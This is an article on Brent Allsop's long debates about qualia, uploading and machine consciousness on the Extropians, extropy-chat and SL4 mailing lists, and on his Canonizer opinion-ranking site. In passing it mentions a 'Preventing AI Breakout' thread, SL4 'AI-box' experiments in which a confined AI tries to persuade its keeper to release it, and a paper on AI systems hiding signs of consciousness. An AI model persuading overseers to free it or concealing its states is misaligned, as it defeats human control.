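# Brent Allsop on the Extropians, extropy-chat and SL4 mailing lists

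## Allsop, the three mailing lists and the dispute about qualia

Brent Allsop is an American software engineer and a transhumanist, meaning he wants people to use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Since at least 1997 he has argued on public mailing lists that qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red or the taste of salt, are physical properties of whatever the brain uses to represent the world. He holds that a computer can describe qualia without having them. If he is right, a machine could outdo people at every task and still feel nothing, and a copy of someone's mind running on an ordinary computer would lack that person's experience.

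Allsop has put the same claim to much the same audience for close to thirty years, and the archives keep the replies next to his posts. The audience also matters because Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all later wrote influential work on the risks of advanced AI, belonged to the Extropians list, the oldest of the three. Its members were already discussing how to keep an AI from escaping its makers' control. The message index *extropians by date* (1999) lists a thread called "Preventing AI Breakout" in mid-December 1999, less than two weeks after Allsop had been posting there about qualia.

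The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Brent Allsop* describes Allsop as a senior software engineer at 3M Health Information Systems, born in 1959, who co-founded the association and in 2006 launched Canonizer, a website that counts support for competing positions on disputed questions. The host who introduced his talk *Ushering in the Millennium* said he had a computer science degree from the University of Utah, with a minor in psychology, and dated his activity in extropian circles to 1994. His posts from the late 1990s carry a Hewlett-Packard address.

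### The lists and their archives

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a non-profit that Max More and Tom Bell founded to promote transhumanism. Bell coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The institute's farewell letter, *Support our future*, dates its founding to 1990, while Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, dates it to 1992. The list opened in 1991. More's philosophy valued self-transformation, "dynamic optimism" and, in its early form, a libertarian faith in spontaneous order.

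Bostrom thought the list was perhaps the most important thing the institute did. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and he remembered Hanson, Anders Sandberg, Hal Finney and Alexander Chislenko as among the more thoughtful regulars. He said the quality of postings on such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but he thought the best discussions of future technology were well ahead of anything in print.

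*Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages on subjects that include quantum computing, gun laws, genetically modified rice, life-extension supplements, the Burning Man festival and how to build a mind. Consciousness was one topic among many, but Allsop was not the only person discussing it. *Re: Emulation vs. Simulation*, a post from March 2001, links to a long string of messages from the spring of 1999 under the heading "Conscious of the hard problem". The "hard problem" is the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processing in the brain comes with any experience.

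In the early 2000s the Extropians list became extropy-chat. One veteran of both, commenting on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, recalled that the old list ran into technical trouble and its members rebuilt it on a new platform, where most of the frequent posters joined them. On 3 May 2006 the Extropy Institute's president, Natasha Vita-More, told subscribers that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute because it considered the mission "essentially completed" (Vita-More (2006), *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*). The institute's list continued, and its messages now carry the tag "ExI". John Clark, who had been arguing with Allsop since 1997, was still posting there in November 2025. In *AI and Consciousness*, Clark (2025) discussed a paper on whether AI systems hide signs of consciousness, which he found interesting though he is "usually not a big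 fan" of the genre.

SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a narrower list run by Yudkowsky. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to 6 February 2000, about six months before the founding of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), the AI research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Subscribers discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. By April 2001, according to Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, they were debating whether to build an open-source "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, and how the institute should handle the press. They also reported on "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out.

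The Extropian and SL4 communities overlapped. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky invited the Extropians to an online SL4 chat on the Extropy Institute's server, warning that the SL4 community preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Clark also posted to SL4. By 2011 the SL4 list was nearly silent, and a subscriber who wanted it formally closed estimated that LessWrong, a newer discussion site, had about a thousand times the activity.

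No post by Allsop to SL4 has turned up, nor has a direct exchange between him and Yudkowsky on any of the three lists. Qualia did come up on SL4, where Michael Wilson's message *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) quotes a remark about "known issues with qualia". Nothing in the archives explains Allsop's apparent absence from SL4, so it isn't evidence of any particular motive.

The surviving record is large but incomplete. The programmer Wei Dai, an early member, hosts copies of both the Extropians and the SL4 archives. His Extropians copy holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and adding extropy-chat brings the total to about 256,000 over two decades. A gap of about a year and a half separates the end of his copy from the start of the extropy-chat archive. The list's first years are even less well preserved. In January 2001 Brian Atkins, then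 director of the Singularity Institute, was still unhappy with what he had and was asking members for a fairly complete archive reaching back through 1996 (Atkins (2001), *Re: Looking for an archive*). Some earlier traces survive elsewhere, such as James Wilson's *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (1994), a set of figures that he forwarded to another list.

One of the earliest of Allsop's posts found so far, Allsop (1997), *Re: advantages of uploading*, is dated 17 June 1997. It continues an argument with Clark about the philosopher Daniel Dennett, so Allsop had clearly started posting before then. If he was active from 1994, there may have been three years of earlier posts, and they may have differed from what he wrote later.

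Dates also need care. The August 2000 index gives its date range as July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some subscribers had set their computers' clocks wrong. A date in a message header is therefore weak evidence unless the surrounding replies agree with it. The archives are more reliable for wording, because members usually quoted the lines they were answering. A single post often preserves both sides of an exchange, even when the message that prompted it is missing.

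### A strawberry, a person and a colour sensor

Suppose a person and a colour sensor, like those paint shops use to match samples, both examine a ripe strawberry. The sensor measures how much light the fruit reflects at different wavelengths, turns the measurements into a number, looks up the matching colour name and prints "red". The person's eyes also measure the light and send signals to the brain, and the person says "red". But the person also sees redness, and this felt quality is called a quale. We cannot tell from the printout whether the sensor has any such quality, because it would print "red" either way.

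Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything that works the same way has the same experience. A functionalist need not say that the paint-shop sensor experiences redness, because it does very little of what people do with colour. It doesn't remember last summer's strawberries, feel hungry, or notice that a red shirt clashes with an orange one. The disagreement starts when engineers add all these abilities, so that the machine processes colour in every respect as a person does. A functionalist will then say that it sees red.

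Someone on the other side will say that it might be a zombie, which in philosophy is a being that behaves as we do but feels nothing. A zombie would call the strawberry red, praise the colour and insist, if asked, that it had experiences. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier joked that zombies differ from people only in their philosophy, so we can detect them only if they are philosophers, and that Dennett is obviously a zombie. The difficulty is serious, because if behaviour is the only evidence, we can't tell a zombie from a person, and a functionalist will ask what the supposed difference is.

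Clark had said that all intelligence was abstract and asked what the other kind could be like. In a reply to Clark of 30 June, Allsop (1997) looked at how each system carries its information. He noted that any physical thing with distinguishable states can stand for something else. A hole in punched paper or a voltage in a chip can mean "red", for example. He called this abstract representation, in which information is carried by something whose own nature does not matter. A voltage can replace the hole without any loss, provided the reader knows the code.

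In the other kind, which Allsop calls phenomenal representation, an experienced quality carries the information, so the nature of the carrier does matter. A brain represents the ripe strawberry with redness. If someone else's brain used greenness for the same fruit, that person could still pick ripe strawberries and would still have learned to say "red", but their experience would differ from ours. In *Re: qualia*, Allsop (1999) wrote that a brain could easily represent light of 700 nanometres, which most of us see as red, with a green quale. He thought greenness itself could not change. He compared qualia to the chemical elements, as a set of basic qualities that science would one day chart.

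The redness is therefore in the head, not on the fruit. Allsop made the same point about pain. He argued that people feel pain in an amputated toe, so the pain must belong to the brain's model of the toe.

The paint-shop machine comes from the same 1999 post. Allsop was willing to call the machine more intelligent about colour than any human being. A 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, far more than the shades a person can tell apart. But he said that no number is anything like red, and that a machine working with numbers alone could "only lie" if asked what red is like. He was replying to Glen Finney, who thought that qualia might or might not emerge in an AI that nobody had designed to have them. Allsop called that absurd. He responded more mildly to Finney's claim that an AI without qualia could still be self-aware and deserve rights. He agreed that abstract machines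 would in time become as powerful as human minds, then returned to the question of what red is like.

Allsop (2000), in *Re: Predictions by Kurzweil*, protested that he meant nothing supernatural or beyond science, though at least one list member came close to taking his view for a belief in souls. He granted that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, could model qualia, but only as an abstract representation that lacked the quality it described. His claim concerned the "physical stuff" that brains use. This makes it substrate-dependent, meaning that whether a system has qualia depends on what it is made of and not only on the computation it performs.

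In the 1997 thread on uploading, Allsop expected that instruments would one day show which qualia a brain uses. He drew a comparison from his own trade. Computers differ in the order in which they store the bytes of a number, and an engineer with the right tools can look inside a machine and see which order it uses. With such instruments for qualia, the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation, would stop being a problem, since nobody would have to rely on what the machine said.

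The comparison is weaker than it looks, because outside observation can settle byte order, and Allsop has elsewhere held that it cannot settle redness. In a later talk, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's summary, he argued that people can detect qualia only through direct experience. The two statements are consistent only if someone can learn which brain process goes with which felt quality. For this Allsop relies on what he calls "effing", a word he took from "ineffable" for conveying to one mind what an experience is like for another. Finney had wondered what would happen if he could wire the output of another person's V4, a brain region that handles colour, into his own. Allsop guessed that effing would take more than that but was sure it would come. He imagined the first person to try it exclaiming that this was what salt tasted like to someone else.

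The question mattered in practice to the Extropians because many of them hoped to survive by uploading. Bostrom describes uploading as scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons, and running the whole structure on a powerful computer. Being the upload should feel like being the original person if functionalism is true, but it may feel like nothing if experience depends on the brain's material. Allsop never gave up on uploading. According to the association's biography, he pictures experience passing gradually into an enhanced digital form, with no copying and deleting.

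A functionalist can challenge Allsop on the lying machine. If it describes red exactly as a person would, for reasons that work exactly as a person's do, then the redness in the person seems to play no part in producing the description. It is then hard to see how anyone's talk about redness, including Allsop's, could be evidence that it exists. If the redness does play a part, a machine that copied everything involved would presumably copy the redness too. Allsop replied in 1999 that he did not need such evidence. He wrote that we might be brains in vats, and wrong about everything outside our own heads, but that we cannot be wrong that our qualia exist. That may satisfy each person about their own qualia, but it gives nobody a way to check whether a machine or another person has them.

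## Arguments on the Extropians list, 1997 to 2004

Allsop put his case to the Extropians repeatedly between 1997 and 2001, usually in reply to someone who had said that a mind is information and can run on anything. His argument began with the claim that red is in the brain. In July 1998 he told Joe Jenkins, who had described uploading as an emulation of the body's atoms, that perception is a chain of causes and effects that starts with 700-nanometre light and ends with red in the brain.

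In February 2000 Allsop added an argument from virtual reality. A virtual world is full of colour, he reasoned, but nobody thinks the computer's memory chips contain redness, so the redness must arise in the viewer's brain. A dream would have been a better example, because a headset still shines red light into the eye.

A member named Mark had said that seeing a tomato amounts to a database entry, "tomato.red = TRUE". Allsop replied on 26 November 1997 that such an entry, unlike red itself, needs an interpreter who knows what the field means and which state of the disk counts as "true".

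Allsop thought scientists had missed such qualities because they asked only how neurons behave, never what it is like for brain matter to behave that way. In 2000 he guessed that the answer lay in the chemistry of a firing synapse, the junction between two neurons. He had already described a test to Clark in 1997. In it, researchers know which brain process goes with the usual taste of salt and find someone whose brain uses a different one. They alter that person's wiring and announce that the next taste will be the one most people get from salt. Allsop expected the person to answer that salt normally tastes nothing like that to them.

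Allsop expected machines to have the same surprise one day. In November 1999 he asked Glen Finney to imagine Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, finally saying "Oh THAT'S what salt tastes like!" Three months later Allsop wrote that people would know such a machine wasn't lying, because they would understand what produces the taste. So he thought machines could feel, but only with the right physical processes.

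In June 2001 he tried to put the question to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* forecast computers more intelligent than people. Kurzweil had signed Allsop's copy at Extro-5, an extropian conference, but was too busy to talk. In *Question for Ray Kurzweil*, Allsop (2001) posted a draft of a letter he planned to email to Kurzweil and asked the list for comments. The post doesn't make clear whether he sent it.

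The letter asked how an AI should answer the question "What is the taste of salt like?", whether it would be lying if it claimed to know, and whether anyone would ever be able to eff the taste to it. Allsop also offered Kurzweil his own paper, "A Qualia Theory of Consciousness". He predicted that within 10 to 20 years scientists would discover the natural processes that have or produce these qualities, but they had not done so by 2021, when the 20 years ended.

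Davin Enigl replied the next day that the salt question was unfair, because an AI shouldn't have to describe the taste of salt when people can't describe it to one another either. Allsop could accept that and keep his point, since he held that people know the taste even though they can't put it into words.

### Clark's replies

Clark thought nobody could ever check a theory like Allsop's. Allsop had replied that we can't be certain anyone went to the moon either, and that we just accept the simplest theory. In *Consciousness*, a post of 16 June answering a message Allsop had sent the day before, Clark (1997) complained that theories of consciousness are "far, far too easy" to invent because they have no objective facts to explain.

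Clark said the moon's existence explains many things, including radar echoes, the tides and the chemistry of the rocks, while the theory that other people have minds explains only their behaviour. If behaviour can occur without consciousness, as Allsop believed, the theory doesn't explain even that, and Clark would have to take seriously the idea that only he was conscious.

This is a good argument against anyone who relies on behaviour alone, but Allsop could also appeal to the physical makeup of brains. In the 1998 post to Jenkins he said that identical arrangements of atoms would produce indistinguishable sensations in two brains. That claim gives him a reason to think other people have experiences, since their brains are built like his, but no such reason to think a computer does.

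Clark drew the opposite conclusion from atoms. All hydrogen atoms are the same, and the matter in his body was quite different from a year before, so he thought his identity had to lie in how the matter was organised. "I am not a noun", he wrote, but "an adjective". He compared information to the soul because it is non-material, has no clear location and could last for ever, though unlike a soul it can be copied and understood.

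When Allsop offered the colour-sensing computer as a zombie that already existed, Clark answered that he meant *intelligent* zombies, and that if he saw an intelligent computer he would conclude it was conscious. He also said that intelligence is impossible without consciousness. He told Allsop that anyone who seems to have qualia obviously does, and in February 2000 he told another member that their existence is "not even debatable" and that redness is probably computable. He considered it a basic fact that intelligence produces consciousness, and thought no theory would explain why.

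The two argued about this again that month in a thread about Kurzweil's predictions. Clark wrote that other people are probably conscious because they act conscious, and that people in deep sleep and the dead probably aren't because they don't. He would reason the same way about someone black, white or "made of stainless steel".

Allsop had proposed, as a trivial case, to define a red sensation as one that represents 700-nanometre light. He thought the question of what red is like was simple, and that people lost sight of it in the complexities of meaning and intelligence. Clark accepted the definition for most purposes but said it was "not nearly good enough" for an objective theory that would tell Allsop how Clark experienced the world. He wrote that he could measure space, a robot's actions and Allsop's actions, but could not even detect Allsop's qualia. In a passage preserved in another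 member's reply, Clark argued that every definition in a dictionary uses other words from the same dictionary, and that no string of them will convey red to someone who has never seen it.

Allsop answered that the brain brings colours, smells and tastes together in one conscious world, where we compare them, and that comparing is by definition measuring. That doesn't meet the objection, because Clark had said that he couldn't detect *Allsop's* qualia, and Allsop replied that each of us can compare our own. To detect another person's qualia he again needed effing, perhaps by merging brains so that two people shared the same experience.

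Clark doubted that even this would work. When Allsop brought up the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat, Clark replied that Allsop might one day learn what it is like for Brent Allsop to be a bat, but never what it is like for a bat. The cryptographer Hal Finney (not the Glen Finney of the salt exchange) had worried in 1997 that a mind-reader would filter the other person's consciousness through their own. Allsop conceded this for complicated feelings such as love, but doubted that it applied to red or salt.

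### Colours switched at birth

In June 1997 Clark argued that if someone had switched his colours on the day he was born, his behaviour today would be no different. Allsop agreed but insisted that Clark's representation of red would still be different. Clark said Allsop had given no evidence for this. Allsop called it absurd to suppose that the experience would be identical, and thought the burden of proof lay with Clark. In the next round, in *Uploading*, Allsop (1997) quoted Clark's answer about glasses that invert colours. Clark said that if he had worn them from birth, his experience would be the same as without them, and that he was convinced of this but couldn't prove it. Allsop replied that Clark couldn't prove it *yet*.

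If a girl had always worn glasses that swapped red and green light, a ripe strawberry would send green light into her eyes. Her parents would call its colour "red", so she would too, and she would pick ripe fruit and stop at traffic lights like everyone else. Allsop's view is that she would see greenness and have learned to call it "red", while Clark's is that she would see red, because what she sees does everything that red does for other people.

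Allsop has to explain what the difference consists in if nothing the girl says or does will ever reveal it. His other views make this harder. He told Clark that red has intrinsic value, far more than the pain of a burnt finger, and that such values motivate us directly. But if red and green differ in value, switching them should change what the girl likes and chooses, and therefore how she behaves. Ramez Naam, who later became a science fiction writer, raised a similar objection in November. Naam (1997) wrote that colours have fairly consistent effects on stress and arousal, so someone for whom all fires turned green would respond to fire differently. He suspected that the thought experiment was impossible. That would be a problem for Clark too, since he proposed the case and also assumed that behaviour would stay the same.

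Clark has to explain why the same behaviour should guarantee the same experience. He argued that in science two things that react in exactly the same way are the same. But the girl's brain does not react in the same way as her neighbour's. Strawberries excite cells in her visual system that leaves excite in his, and a good enough scanner would show the difference. A rule about outward behaviour gives Clark no reason to disregard it.

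Allsop expected effing to settle the matter and convince one of them that he had been wrong. His test probably couldn't do that. Suppose researchers give the girl the brain state that other people have when they look at a strawberry. She has always had that state when looking at leaves, so she says "green". Allsop would take this as proof that her red was never like ours. Clark could say he expected the same answer, because in her brain that state had always gone with leaves and the word "green".

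Clark also asked how Allsop could know that a theory had correctly predicted someone's experience without an independent way of knowing what that experience was. Allsop proposed "self calibration", in which people watch their own brains, note which process goes with which feeling, and then apply the results to others. Clark pointed out that no two brains are identical, whereas Allsop had said that only identical physical phenomena match in every quality. Allsop answered that brains may differ as a whole and still share basic ingredients, as different objects can contain the same gold. This is a hypothesis about brains that research could disprove. Hal Finney thought that a theory would be widely accepted if it accurately predicted people's sensations and those people confirmed the predictions, though he thought it would be difficult to extend to animals.

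Others on the list agreed that experience depends on something physical but did not accept Allsop's conclusion. In November 1997 Anders Sandberg called the stuff of consciousness "instantiated information". He could imagine a computer with the right software experiencing red, though he couldn't be sure until he tried. Allsop asked whether Sandberg would be happy to know saltiness only as a single bit, plus a table of everything people had said about the taste. Naam objected that this was an incredibly simple machine to credit with intelligence. Tasting salt involves thousands of sensors and at least tens of thousands of neurons, and he thought any being that represented salt richly enough would necessarily experience it.

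Late in 1999 Allsop suggested that evolution had used qualia because they represent information well and motivate robustly. Clark replied that, if so, an intelligent computer would be easier to build with qualia than without, and Allsop needn't worry that the computer was lying when it reported having them.

### Yudkowsky's noncomputable qualia

Yudkowsky answered the same argument from Clark that September, saying that a design that worked for evolution might save on hardware, but engineers could get equal results with more computing power or better programming. Allsop could have used that answer. In 1999 he and Yudkowsky both thought that qualia were physical and that no program could produce them by itself.

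In March of that year Yudkowsky told Joe Jenkins that he had once believed in "Strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for a mind. He gave it up after trying to define, without reference to an observer, when a physical process carries out a given computation. Dan Fabulich later illustrated the problem with a computer that paints black and white marks on paper. We need a translation rule, such as black for 0 and white for 1, to say what the computer is computing, and a different rule may give a different computation.

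In June a member, apparently Hal Finney, spelled out the inference that if there is no fact about which computation a system is running, but it is a definite fact that Yudkowsky has qualia, then his qualia can't be mere computation. Allsop had relied on much the same premise when he told Mark that data, unlike red, need an interpreter.

Allsop and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a mind without qualia would do. Allsop supposed that an abstract simulation of a person would run perfectly well. In July 1997 he told Hal Finney that memories brought back from one would record feelings that nobody had felt. Yudkowsky expected the simulation to fail. In September 1999 he told the writer Damien Broderick that an upload lacking the "ineffable something" in our neurons would "keel over and die". However, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, told Finney that naturally evolved beings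 without qualia could have complete personalities and even debate whether machines have emotions. But he thought they would not argue about the redness of red.

Four days later Yudkowsky rejected the idea that the world is full of "specks of proto-consciousness" which produce consciousness when properly combined. He argued that everyone would act the same if someone removed the specks, because a computer's operations act on data and not on specks. He then borrowed a code from Chalmers for describing what it would take to simulate, produce and explain consciousness.

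| Philosopher or scientist | Simulate | Produce | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dennett | computation | computation | computation |
| John Searle | computation | physics | physics |
| David Chalmers | computation | computation | neither |
| Roger Penrose, and Yudkowsky in 1999 | physics | physics | physics |

Yudkowsky held that only Dennett's row and his own were consistent. He argued that anything about consciousness that we notice and want explained must affect what we do, so a perfect simulation would have to contain it. Allsop's posts seem to put him in Searle's row, which this argument rules out. But Yudkowsky was replying to someone else, apparently Hal Finney again, and did not mention Allsop. Allsop also thought that qualia affect what we do, since the difference between red and green lets us pick a cherry out of the leaves. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a machine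 could pick the cherry without qualia.

Yudkowsky's view led him to propose a "Chalmers Test" in a post to Clark on 21 September 1999. He wrote that a computer is conscious if it starts talking about qualia without being primed. The programmer must not have told it to lie or given it old issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Yudkowsky ruled out faking, which the Turing test allows, because people had written so little coherent material about consciousness that a machine could match the average human by parroting it. Allsop's android also reveals itself by a remark, but Allsop would believe it only after inspecting what produced the taste. To accept Yudkowsky's test, Allsop would have had to give up the idea that an abstract machine can model qualia.

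Allsop and Yudkowsky came closest to a direct exchange in the "qualia" thread in November 1999. On the evening of the 29th, Fabulich quoted Yudkowsky's opinion that qualia result from processes no Turing machine can compute, and about an hour later Allsop posted his message to Glen Finney. Four hours later, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list in *Dead horse* to give up the subject by voluntary consensus, and apologised for having mentioned it. He did not single out Allsop. Clark replied to Allsop in the thread again the next day. An index that Ken Clements compiled in 2001 lists about fifty messages from that quarter of the year under the heading "q*****".

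### Porter's distinction and Yudkowsky's reversal

In July 2001, Mitchell Porter replied to John Stick and Emil Gilliam on SL4 in *noncomputability* (Porter, 2001). Porter's example of something noncomputable is the halting problem. No single program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a process in the brain could do this, an ordinary computer could not fully predict the brain.

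Substrate-dependence is a separate matter, and Porter compared it to charge and mass. A computer can calculate the path of a charged particle without becoming charged. Similarly, qualia might depend on the brain's material but still change in ways that a Turing machine could predict, in which case a computer could simulate consciousness without creating it. Porter considered this the simplest position. He saw very little evidence that human thought does anything noncomputable, and he shared the doubt about whether physical systems have objective computational states.

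This is also the position Allsop had taken in February 2000, when he said that Turing machines can model qualia. In 1999 Yudkowsky held the stronger view that computation could not even simulate consciousness. Porter, interpreting a milder remark from March 2001, suspected that by "noncomputable" Yudkowsky meant something like substrate-dependent, but the 1999 posts don't fit that reading well. A computer emulation of a brain that kept talking about redness would have refuted Yudkowsky's 1999 view but not Allsop's, because Allsop would have called it a good abstract model.

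By October 2004 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Robin Lee Powell had noticed that Yudkowsky denied on one page of his website that the human mind is Turing-computable, but affirmed on another that human thought is. In *Human mind Turing computable according to Eliezer*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied on SL4 that he had sided with Penrose, the physicist who argues that the mind is not computable, probably until about late 2002.

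He said he used to believe that computing elements, however arranged, would "never add up to quales". He now thought he had been wrong to look for a mysterious substance to fill a mysterious gap in his knowledge. Chemists had done the same with phlogiston, and biologists with *élan vital*, the supposed life force. In both cases ordinary physics turned out to be enough, and the explanation came from a higher level of organisation, not from a special property of the basic parts.

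The post names Porter as someone who still held the old view and does not mention Allsop. The criticism also applies to Allsop, because he wanted to explain redness by a quality of the brain's basic materials. He could answer that the vitalists were trying to explain what living things do, such as growing and reproducing, and that redness is something more than what the brain does. That answer would persuade only people who already agree with him about redness. Yudkowsky had not explained redness either. He wrote only that he had begun to see that the answer would not take the form he had once assumed.

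## Canonizer and the invitations to list members

On 21 February 2000, in the thread about Kurzweil's predictions, a member who signed as KPJ asked whether there was a FAQ on the subject. Allsop replied that he didn't know of one but was working on one, and asked whether anyone wanted to help. No finished version has turned up.

A FAQ would have been hard to write because it usually gives one answer to each question, and Allsop and Clark couldn't agree on what someone would see after wearing colour-inverting glasses from birth. As early as 7 July 1997, Allsop told Clark that they were starting to repeat themselves and that Clark was still entirely missing his point.

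On Canonizer, which Allsop launched in 2006, each side writes its own answer and the site counts each answer's supporters. In *Canonizer 2.0*, Allsop (2018) gave the list his fullest explanation of why this was needed. He complained that every expert on consciousness writes a book or article in a private vocabulary, sorts the rival theories into groups, often wrongly, and then attacks them. Readers conclude that nobody agrees on anything, he said, because nobody writes about what the experts share.

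The list discussions only partly support this. In 2001 Porter had to guess whether Yudkowsky's "noncomputable" meant "substrate-dependent", and an agreed glossary would have helped him. But Clark and Allsop mostly understood each other's words. They disagreed about what could count as evidence of another person's experience, and better terminology would not have ended that disagreement.

### How the site counts support

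Each topic on Canonizer is a disputed question, and the camps under it form a tree. Members state what most of them accept in a broad camp at the top and their differences in sub-camps below it. Support for a sub-camp also counts towards the camp above. Every camp has a forum for arguments, so that its statement can stay short.

Anyone can propose a change to a camp's statement, including people who don't support the camp. The proposal waits a week, during which a single supporter of the camp can block it by objecting. The proposer can then start a competing camp or move the disputed passage into a sub-camp.

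In March 2010 Edward Miller warned a transhumanist discussion group that bots can fill a wiki with spam if nobody looks at it for as little as 30 days. In *wiki tool*, Allsop (2010) answered that Canonizer doesn't have this problem, because supporters can stop any change. But they have to notice the change first, because the site treats a week's silence as agreement. If all of a camp's members had stopped checking the site, almost any change would go through, and their names would stay under the new text.

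Members can support more than one camp by listing their choices in order of preference, and the site turns the order into numbers. They can also delegate their support to another member whose judgement they trust.

The reader then decides whose support to count by choosing what Allsop calls a canonizing algorithm. One algorithm treats everybody equally, while another gives extra weight to "mind experts", whom other participating experts have ranked. Allsop told the 2010 group that a reader could even count only transhumanist students in Salt Lake City.

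An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose thirteen people have signed up to a topic on whether a computer sees red if it processes colour exactly as a person does. Seven ordinary members and one expert say it does, because function is enough. Two ordinary members and three experts say it also needs the right material.

| Weighting the reader chooses (invented figures) | Function is enough | Material matters |
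|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts once | 8 | 5 |
| Each expert counts five times | 12 | 17 |
| Only experts count | 1 | 3 |

The functionalists lead in the first row and trail in the other two, although nobody's view changes. The result also depends on who qualifies as an expert. If the reader keeps the second weighting but counts two of the three experts in the "material" camp as ordinary members, that camp falls to 9 and the functionalists lead again.

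Allsop regards this freedom as the main attraction. In his April 2012 talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, he imagined each person picking a couple of hundred experts and asking what they all thought about a moral question. He acknowledged that one person's expert is another person's "spiritually blind person". The method would help most with a subject like medication, where someone may know which doctors to trust without knowing the answer. It would help much less with qualia, because people tend to judge a philosopher's competence partly by whether the philosopher agrees with them, so a functionalist might pick other functionalists and find a consensus for functionalism.

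### What Allsop asked people to do

When the 2010 group was compiling a list of speakers, Allsop suggested that members rank them on Canonizer. He also nominated Steven Lehar, who was near the top of the site's ranking of mind experts and was a leading supporter of representational qualia theory. Allsop promotes this theory, which holds that we are directly aware of the qualities of the brain's representations, not of the things they represent. He told the group that the theory also had implications for uploading, since effing would remove the worry about whether an uploaded copy is the same person.

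Ben Hyink called the ranking idea interesting but also wanted a list based on merit. He said Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, might not be the most popular personality but deserved a place for his work.

On 14 July 2012 Allsop brought the consciousness survey to extropy-chat with an open letter to Dennett and another philosopher, Keith Frankish. In *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"*, Allsop (2012) described a new camp, Representational Functionalism, that had formed around Dennett's ideas but still trailed Property Dualism, broadly the view that brains are physical but have felt qualities that an ordinary physical description leaves out.

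The property dualists were drafting an attack on the claim, often attributed to Dennett, that we only seem to have qualia. Dennett's supporters answered that he couldn't mean this literally, because it would be contradictory to say that we only seem to have the experiences we seem to have. They thought he was denying only magical properties beyond the causal workings of physics. Allsop asked Dennett which reading was right, and asked everyone else how many experts found the supporters' answer inadequate.

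Allsop invited people to help edit the drafts whatever their theory. But the three drafts he linked to were all for property dualist camps, so a functionalist who accepted would have been helping to edit the case against functionalism. This was an odd way to recruit opponents, though it may have strengthened that case by removing misreadings of Dennett.

In a follow-up on the PhilPapers philosophy forum, Allsop reported that Dennett had replied and that the reply had led to a new sub-camp, "Dennett's Predictive Bayesian Coding Theory". Dennett had not yet addressed the question in the letter, but Allsop wrote that all the representational functionalists, "now including" Dennett, accepted the important doctrines of representational qualia theory. They simply defined a quale in a "light" way, and Dennett thought it best to ignore qualia or to "quine" them, his joke verb for denying that something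 exists.

This is Allsop's account alone, and he doesn't say whether Dennett wrote or signed the new camp's statement. Even if Dennett did, a reader learns little from the size of a camp that includes both men, since they could agree that redness isn't on the surface of the strawberry and still disagree about whether a computer could have it. The site's rules encourage such broad agreement. Allsop told the list in 2018 that members are keen to find shared wording because splitting a camp reduces its influence.

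### Wallace's questions

On 21 December 2018 Allsop announced Canonizer 2.0 to his "fellow extropians". He said a little money in Ether, a cryptocurrency, had made the new version possible, and linked to a video by his partner Jim Bennett. This time he also asked for money, writing that anyone interested could "invest", though legally he had to call it a donation until the company could sell digital tokens as securities. A member who signs as spike was pleased, but said it seemed a long time since the list had heard from Allsop and asked where he had been.

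William Flynn Wallace, a social psychologist, had looked at the website and still didn't know what Allsop was doing. If it involved surveys, he wanted to know who was designing them and how they were qualified, because the wording of a question can sway opinions "wildly and inaccurately".

Allsop replied that Canonizer was not a traditional survey. He said Chalmers had raised the same concern years before, then "stole my idea" and carried it out the traditional way in the PhilPapers survey of philosophers. Allsop called the result a disaster and said it had reinforced the false belief that the field had no consensus. Nothing else in the thread supports the accusation, and more than one person could have thought of surveying philosophers.

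Wallace wasn't satisfied. Allsop had said he next wanted to use the site for topics like global warming, and Wallace asked who the respondents would be, how Allsop would choose them in a statistically appropriate way, and who would check the data. He expected answers about consciousness to stay much the same from year to year, at least from people like Dennett, while opinions on global warming might vary widely.

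The next day Allsop admitted that "we are completely failing at communicating" how people should use the site, and tried again to explain it. He compared it to Wikipedia, where the crowd does the checking. When Wikipedia's editors can't agree, they could move the disputed part to Canonizer, where each side would state its view and say what evidence would make it abandon that view. Researchers would then run those experiments until only one camp remained, and the settled answer could go back to Wikipedia.

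Wallace (2018), in *Canonizer 2.0*, answered about three hours later that this was "much clearer - I think". He now understood that Allsop was setting up a forum and leaving its users to supply and check the data. He thought it was a very good idea and said he would probably get involved, but warned that this didn't mean it had market value. He couldn't give money but offered suggestions.

Allsop had a reasonable answer to the worry about wording. Supporters write their own statement and can veto changes, so nobody has to choose between options that a pollster has worded badly. Users can also add a camp for a missing view, which avoids a problem with fixed lists. *Consciousness – where are we?*, a February 2019 post on the blog Conscious Entities, criticised a survey of theories of consciousness for giving respondents a very short list that left out illusionism, quantum theories and panpsychism,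 the view that mind is present throughout nature.

Allsop never answered the question about sampling. If Canonizer is the forum that Wallace described, it can be useful whoever takes part. But sampling matters a great deal if the site measures what experts think, and Allsop had been using it for that since at least 2010.

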